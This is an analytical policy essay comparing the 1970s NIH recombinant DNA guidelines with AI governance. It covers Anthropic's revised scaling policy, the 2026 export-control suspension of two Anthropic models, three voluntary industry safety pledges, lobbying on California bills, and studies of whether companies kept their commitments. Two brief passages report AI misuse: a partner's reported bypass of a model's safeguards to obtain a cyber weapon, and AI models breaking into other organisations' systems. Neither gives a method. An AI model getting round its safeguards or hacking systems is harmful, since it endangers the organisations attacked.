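NIH relaxed the Guidelines in January 1979, two and a half years after issuing them, whereas Congress took 38 years to deal with food additives. This speed is the best evidence for Fredrickson's view that guidelines suit a fast-changing field. The same revision set out procedures for later changes and made researchers' own institutions responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules. NIH was therefore giving more control to the organisations whose work it was supposed to oversee, at the same time as it was bringing the precautions into line with the evidence.

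A company can revise its own rules even more easily. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. After several smaller revisions, version 3.0 dropped that general promise in February 2026. The company now distinguishes the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it would still delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, some with outside review, and a list of safety goals against which people could judge its progress.

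Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that testing had proved less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments, meanwhile, had been slow to act on AI safety.

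Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read an early draft and told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible, and a promise that it could not keep would have misled people. But rivals were always likely to continue development, and a promise to pause is most valuable when they do. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company may relax its rules in response to the others, the least careful developer can influence all the frameworks.

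NIH and Anthropic also relaxed their rules for different reasons. NIH lowered its requirements because the experiments looked safer than people had feared. Anthropic did not claim that its models had become less dangerous. It relaxed its promise because it seemed futile to keep the promise alone and because the tests were unclear, though unclear tests had been a reason for caution in 1975. RAC debated its changes in public meetings, and NIH published the transcripts, whereas Anthropic's leaders could decide among themselves and announce the result.

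Legislators can weaken statutes too, and the Commission has proposed postponing parts of the EU AI Act. But it had to persuade the European Parliament and the member states, which gave opponents time to object before anything changed. This slow process delays improvements as well as weakening, so whether it is an advantage depends on which is more likely. Weakening seems the greater danger when a company is in a race.

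### Whether the people bound by the rules accept them

Acceptance matters most where nobody can inspect every laboratory, because scientists can ignore a rule they think ill-informed or move the work to a country without one. The NIH Guidelines gained that acceptance, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, though no American statute could have required it. Professional norms can spread across borders more easily than law, which is also an advantage for AI because companies in several countries build advanced models.

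But not all scientists accepted the rules. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would regulate research it also funded. Others were already tiring of the voluntary terms before NIH issued the Guidelines. Frontier developers have an obvious reason to find their own frameworks acceptable, since they wrote them and can change them, but that doesn't mean they follow them.

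Public confidence in a rule also matters, as well as acceptance by the people who follow it. Fredrickson learned this after Joseph Califano, the secretary of HEW, asked him in 1978 to add lay members to RAC, including a lay chairman. He agreed with reservations, fearing that people without scientific training would not grasp the technology. He came to support the change when he saw that the new members, under the former congressman Ray Thornton, helped to calm the political argument.

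### When the government acted within hours

Defenders of law have two replies to the pacing problem. First, a statute need not contain the technical detail, because a legislature can set the duties and penalties and let an agency write the standards, as the 1977 recombinant DNA bills would have done with the Guidelines. Second, a government can act very quickly when it already has the power, as the United States did in June 2026.

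On 2 June President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on AI and cybersecurity. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for sharing these models with the government before wider release. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in its section on these measures authorised mandatory licensing or approval before release.

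According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary scheme might miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short.

Ten days after the order, before the framework was complete, the Commerce Department used export controls, a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own employees, to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that this took a matter of hours and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

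The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

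Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company by sending it a letter, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. If so, officials could move fast in 2026 because Congress had delegated a broad power eight years earlier. But it was unclear whether that power covered people who use a model over the internet while the model stays on American servers. Export controls had not traditionally reached foreign users of online software, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them. This is the second harm on Bennett Moses's list, uncertainty about how an old law applies to something new.

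The government reversed course almost as quickly. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the whole sequence flip-flopping.

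The government took a model away from every user in an evening, which no voluntary body has ever done. The episode is a strong reply to the claim that government is too slow, but a much less convincing example of good regulation. Rozenshtein points out that the ban cut off foreign employees of Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to repair the fault. The digital rights group EFF objected that models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary scheme, and that the controls kept security teams from using the best tools to find and fix weaknesses. The state's quick action seems to have fitted the technology worse than a slower rule informed by technical advice would have.

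The letter also changed what "voluntary" meant for other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation, which published *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the testing programme an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion from the left in August, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the president had taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress, and that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure how much that threat affected its decision, but its chief executive called the limited launch "bad news", so the company was not acting on its own preference.

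The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Secrecy was still the main complaint in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported in Lawfare that people did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer's published safety framework has weaknesses, but it at least lets outsiders read the current rules.

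Officials may sometimes need to block a model before a legislature can meet, and Conner accepted in the August article that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. He wanted Congress to grant a temporary power to block models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Rozenshtein also called on Congress to set standards and a defined process. By the time the letter arrived, Anthropic, which had written the first voluntary framework, was also asking for a statute. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

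## Whether AI companies' pledges have held off legislation

Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading AI companies made three joint safety pledges, and Congress passed no general safety law for frontier models. Some critics think the pledges helped prevent one. But Anthropic was asking for a statute when it signed the third pledge, and other governments kept making binding rules. The prospects for legislation also differed from pledge to pledge, with a law close in some places and remote in others.

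| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | What lawmakers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 15 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, mark AI-generated content | Biden issued a binding executive order in October 2023; Congress passed no statute |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | Publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too dangerous | The EU AI Act took effect; California's governor vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53 |
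| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | Congress had passed no law by early December 2026 |

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. The companies promised to test new models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to GPT-4.

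The companies wrote that they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and Biden said at the announcement that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and oversight. This suggests the commitments were meant to precede legislation rather than prevent it. However, a company that thought regulation unlikely could have accepted the commitments' wording without giving anything up.

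Binding rules came just over three months after the July pledges. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. This turned part of the July promise about sharing information into a legal duty. The duty lasted until 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which he could not have done with a statute.

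Congress also became more active on AI after the pledges. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. At the first forum, everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, which recommended large increases in research funding and left regulation to the Senate's committees. None of the committees' bills on frontier models became law, but the senators behind them clearly did not consider the companies' promises enough.

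Companies were less welcoming of regulation when a specific law was close. OpenAI's Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency. A month later *Time* magazine reported, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU AI Act. That November, with the Act nearly finished, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general-purpose models instead of binding duties. Two start-ups that built such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had opposed the stricter rules. The European Parliament resisted the proposal, and the final Act kept binding duties.

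### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The second pledge was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

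Legislators went ahead without waiting to see how the pledges worked. On the day of the announcement, the EU's member states gave the AI Act final approval, and California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The timing was a coincidence, since both votes had been in preparation for months.

The pledge might more plausibly have stopped a law in Britain, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea. A new Labour government promised in July 2024 to bring in binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, and a year later it had not published a bill. However, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed to stay in step with the Trump administration, a reason unrelated to the promises made in Seoul.

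### Lobbying on SB 1047 and election spending

SB 1047 is the best test of how companies behaved when a law on frontier models had a real chance of passing. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm. Much of this resembled what the companies had promised in Seoul, and Wiener, the bill's author, argued that he was asking large developers to do only what they had already committed to doing.

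OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because the subject involved national security. He also argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that the bill would make developers who release their models openly liable for what other people did with those models. Neither company argued mainly that voluntary commitments had made a law unnecessary.

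In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency from his bill and to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. He made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill outright.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for regulating models by size and cost, which might overlook smaller but equally dangerous systems. He did not cite the companies' pledges as a reason for the veto, and he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

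In 2025 OpenAI more directly offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for fewer legal duties. In March it proposed to the White House that companies which worked voluntarily with a federal testing centre should gain protection from some state AI laws. In August it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These proposals are much better evidence of intent than the pledges themselves, but they targeted state laws, and OpenAI was arguing for national standards at the same time. California enacted SB 53 anyway, with Anthropic's support, and New York followed in December 2025 with its own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act.

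By then the argument had moved into election campaigns. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman (using his own money, not OpenAI's) and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political group backed by more than $100 million. The group wanted one national policy instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta also set up groups to spend tens of millions of dollars on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company that only wanted to look responsible would not need to spend that much on electing people who might regulate it, although Anthropic may also expect strict rules to suit it better than they suit its rivals.

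### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The third pledge followed a run of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September 2026 Trump had lunch with a group of technology executives at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six of them signed the accord with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges, did not sign, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch.

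The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four steps:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
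2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of the steps or had already promised them. In the earlier Seoul pledge, companies agreed not to build or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits, but the four steps of 2026 don't specify any circumstances in which a company must stop.

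The White House announced no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to do so, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He did say that he expected to catch people who misused the models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct.

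The signatories left room for legislation, writing, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps." That is a weaker statement about law than companies made in 2023, when they expected regulations to replace their promises. But a document meant to rule out legislation would not have mentioned it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

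Trump was more definite. He promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth, and his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

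### The bill that failed on the same day

While the executives were in Washington, the Senate did not pass a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Such a request fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, did.

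The bill would have gone well beyond the accord. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

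Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal law should deal with the growing number of state AI laws, described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. His reported reasons did not include the accord. The White House published the accord's text only later that day, after Warner had made his request on the Senate floor, though Cruz may have known it was coming.

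One of the bill's sponsors, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, came closer to connecting the two events. He asked whether senators trusted companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history to regulate themselves when they could maximise their share value instead. Roll Call also reported the lunch and the failed bill side by side, without suggesting one had caused the other.

The clearest link came from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had attended the lunch. He did not commit to any legislation, and instead of describing what he wanted in a law, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. That is some evidence that the accord helped forestall legislation. But Johnson also gave reporters two reasons that would have applied without the accord: an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology,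 and consensus was "elusive".

### What Congress was doing before the accord

Federal legislation was already in trouble when the companies signed. In July, Warner had proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced models in a separate bill, which Axios covered in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Cruz was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

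The momentum did not last. Three other proposals were circulating in mid-September, including Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of them to advance. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance to act before the November elections "essentially shut".

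Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his request also failed, nearly two weeks before the accord.

Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, Cruz and Klobuchar told reporters that their talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not consider the bill until after the election because the two parties had not agreed on it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The accord could have caused the breakdown only if news that it was being negotiated had already reduced the pressure on senators, and none of these reports suggests that it had.

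### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. The administration assigned a new task force to follow it up, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

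The dates came on 3 December, after task force officials met the six companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to set minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

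These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But they mostly cover the start of the work rather than its results. Auditors have no date by which they must finish, and the list doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. Each company also writes its own timetable and minimum standards, so one could meet every deadline with a slow timetable and easy standards. The dates are voluntary, like the rest of the accord.

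### What the companies want from the law

Several signatories have published their own proposals for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of five developers, four of which had signed the Joint Commitment. It was written for Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication.

| Company | Government's power over new models | Outside audits | Signed in September 2026 |
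|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block dangerous ones | Yes, with rules to keep assessors independent | Yes |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre tests models; no position on blocking them | Yes, as part of every state law | Yes |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yes, every year | Yes |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Through licensing | No |
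| Meta | No review before release; government sees partly trained models | Not mentioned | Yes |

The companies' positions differ greatly. Anthropic's plan would let officials stop a release, and the company would accept a federal law that overrides state laws only if that law were at least as strong as its plan. OpenAI treats state laws as a route to a national standard. Google's auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own procedures, which is much closer to the third step of the Joint Commitment than to the agency in Anthropic's plan. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Meta did not mention external audits, yet Zuckerberg signed an accord that calls for them.

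Meta may therefore have accepted more in a voluntary accord than it was asking for in law. This could be a sign of good faith, or Meta may have accepted an audit without penalties because it could set the terms. The accord was much weaker than the measure Anthropic wanted, and a company can reasonably accept a small step while asking for a larger one.

A company risks little by asking for regulation that Congress is unlikely to pass. Its response to a particular bill is better evidence of whether it wants regulation, and that record is mixed. Anthropic weakened California's SB 1047 before cautiously favouring it, and then endorsed SB 53. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later. OpenAI's preference for federal rules partly explains its opposition, but opposing state laws meant accepting no law while Congress was deadlocked.

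### Critics and defenders of the accord

Shortly before the accord, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued against relying on the industry in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* and called for ways to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. After the signing, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers could reduce the risks. In his view, developers make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences.

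Pascal's argument is about whether promises can work, and it would apply even if every company had signed in good faith. Anthropic had cited the same competitive pressure when it dropped its promise to pause, and an agreement without penalties doesn't remove that pressure. Schatz's complaint about share sales comes closer to questioning the companies' motives, but he was describing their incentives and had no evidence of a plan to stop a bill.

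Defenders of the accord make a modest case. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but also thought it left questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Their best argument is that Congress had nothing ready to pass. If the choice in September 2026 was between this accord and no new federal measure, outside audits were an improvement, however weak.

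That argument holds only if the accord doesn't make a later law less likely. Duball calls the accord a "stopgap" until federal legislation. A stopgap is useful if legislators replace it with a law, but it can also let them put off the subject for years.

### Whether the companies meant to forestall a law

The pledges themselves are poor evidence that companies intended to hold off legislation. The companies that made pledges in 2023 wrote that regulation would replace them, and those that did so in 2026 accepted that a law might make sense. OpenAI's 2025 proposals are much stronger evidence, because they offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules. So at least one major company has tried to use voluntary measures to reduce its legal duties. That doesn't establish what the other signatories wanted, and Anthropic's spending and its support for SB 53 suggest the opposite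 intention.

The evidence is clearer for Trump than for the companies. He opposed new safety rules, said that AI firms should police themselves, and presented the accord as the way for them to do it. In the recombinant DNA debate, scientists tried to keep politicians away, whereas in 2026 the president encouraged an industry to govern itself when part of that industry wanted a law. This resembles Lyon's model, in which a government turns to a voluntary agreement because opposition has blocked something stronger, except that here much of the opposition came from the president who made the agreement.

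The companies had other reasons to sign. The hacking incidents had frightened people, and the White House meeting was meant to address those fears. The companies also faced a growing risk of lawsuits. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, which might be more willing to regulate them. Under the theory of Maxwell and colleagues, companies have no need to offer anything unless they face a serious threat of a law, so a stalled Congress cannot explain the accord by itself, but the expectation of a more active one in 2027 could explain part of it.

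### Whether the pledges had that effect

Congress passed no frontier AI law after any of the three pledges, but this is weak evidence that the pledges held off legislation. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and most of the others fail for reasons unrelated to any voluntary code.

A bill's failure after a pledge is weak evidence that the pledge stopped it if the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a pledge has no effect and that it stops a bill completely. If the bill had only a 5% chance of passing without the pledge, its failure should raise the observer's confidence that the pledge works from 50% to only about 51%. If the bill had an 80% chance, its failure should raise that confidence to about 83%.

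In September 2026, Congress seemed unlikely to pass an AI law even without the accord. Senators had said before the accord that nothing would pass until after the election, and Warner's bill needed the consent of every senator. In 1977, by contrast, most observers expected a recombinant DNA law, so its failure needed explaining. The accord could still matter later by making voters or legislators less interested in a law. Malhotra and colleagues found that effect strongest when a whole industry took part, but Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the accord.

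State legislatures offer better evidence of whether the pledges held off legislation, because a law had a real chance of passing there. California and New York both passed laws on frontier developers after the pledges of 2023 and 2024. California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed for reasons he did not connect with the pledges. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature used voluntary practice as an argument for a statute, noting that major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

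There is no good evidence that the pledges stopped a law that would otherwise have passed, and legislators mostly went ahead where a law was likely.

### Whether the pledges narrowed the law

There is a stronger case that pledges narrowed legislation than that they prevented it. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. SB 53 dropped these and relied mainly on published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Its central duty, publishing a safety framework, came from what companies already did voluntarily. It also lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves one, a limited version of what OpenAI had asked for.

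The pledges were only one influence on that change. Newsom's veto, the advice of an expert group he had convened, and the companies' lobbying all came between the two bills. Wiener might have written a narrower bill after the veto even if no company had published a framework. But once the frameworks existed, a law about disclosure was much easier to write than one that defined a safe model.

The Joint Commitment could have the same influence on Congress. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested on the day of the signing that legislators might learn from the "self-imposed regs" that companies thought they could work within. A law that copied the four steps would require developers to arrange audits and board reviews, but not to show a model to the government 45 days before release or let officials block it. Senate proposals from before the accord included both of those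 ideas. If a later bill matched the four steps but left both out, that would be good evidence that the companies' promises had narrowed the law.

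## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can stand in for a law only if companies behave differently because of them. This is hard to check because most of what AI companies promised to do happens inside the companies, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance under the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Researchers at first relied on what the companies published. In 2026 a few also saw internal records, which did not always match what the companies had published.

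### Scores on the White House commitments

The most thorough study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), splits the eight commitments in the 2023 White House pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, becomes three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

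The researchers then searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each indicator. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. The study covered 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers each scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

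The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.) Their next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They scored highest on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but that average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark and could pass automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

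| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports on what its models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports on uses its models are unsuited to | 15 |
| Sharing of information with other companies | 9 |
| A forum that actually shares information on risks | 7 |
| Adversarial testing that covers every risk named in the pledge | 2 |
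| Sharing of non-public information with government | 2 |
| Safety teams with real resources or authority | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support for helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did well on promises that required little of them. Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them, and every company got credit for taking part in a forum by joining the same government consortium. Far fewer could show that they had shared non-public information with the government or given a safety team real authority.

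Some of the low scores reflect a badly designed pledge. The White House asked every signatory for the same things, including companies that mostly build on other companies' models and have few model weights to guard. Some promises, such as to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", were also so vague that the researchers had to invent a standard.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the pledge better. If so, the scores partly measure what those companies would have done anyway. The study has no scores from before the pledge, so it cannot show that the pledge changed any company's conduct.

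### What public documents can show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Eleven companies may have left their model weights unprotected, or some may have protected them well without saying so. Withholding details can be sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

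The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

Public evidence is most reliable for promises to publish something, because anyone can check whether a company has published the results of a safety test. Public documents seldom show whether managers read those results or delayed a release because of them. A company that wanted a better score could also improve its documents before improving its practices.

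### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

The Seoul commitments of 2024 included an easily checked promise to publish a safety framework. When the deadline came in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with published frameworks, by which time four more companies had joined the original sixteen.

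The promise to hold back any model whose risks exceed a certain limit matters more than the paperwork but is much harder to check, because the company sets the limit, judges whether a model has exceeded it, and may change the limit later. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. If a company withdraws a promise before having to act on it, a tracker that compares its conduct with the current text of its framework would still show full compliance.

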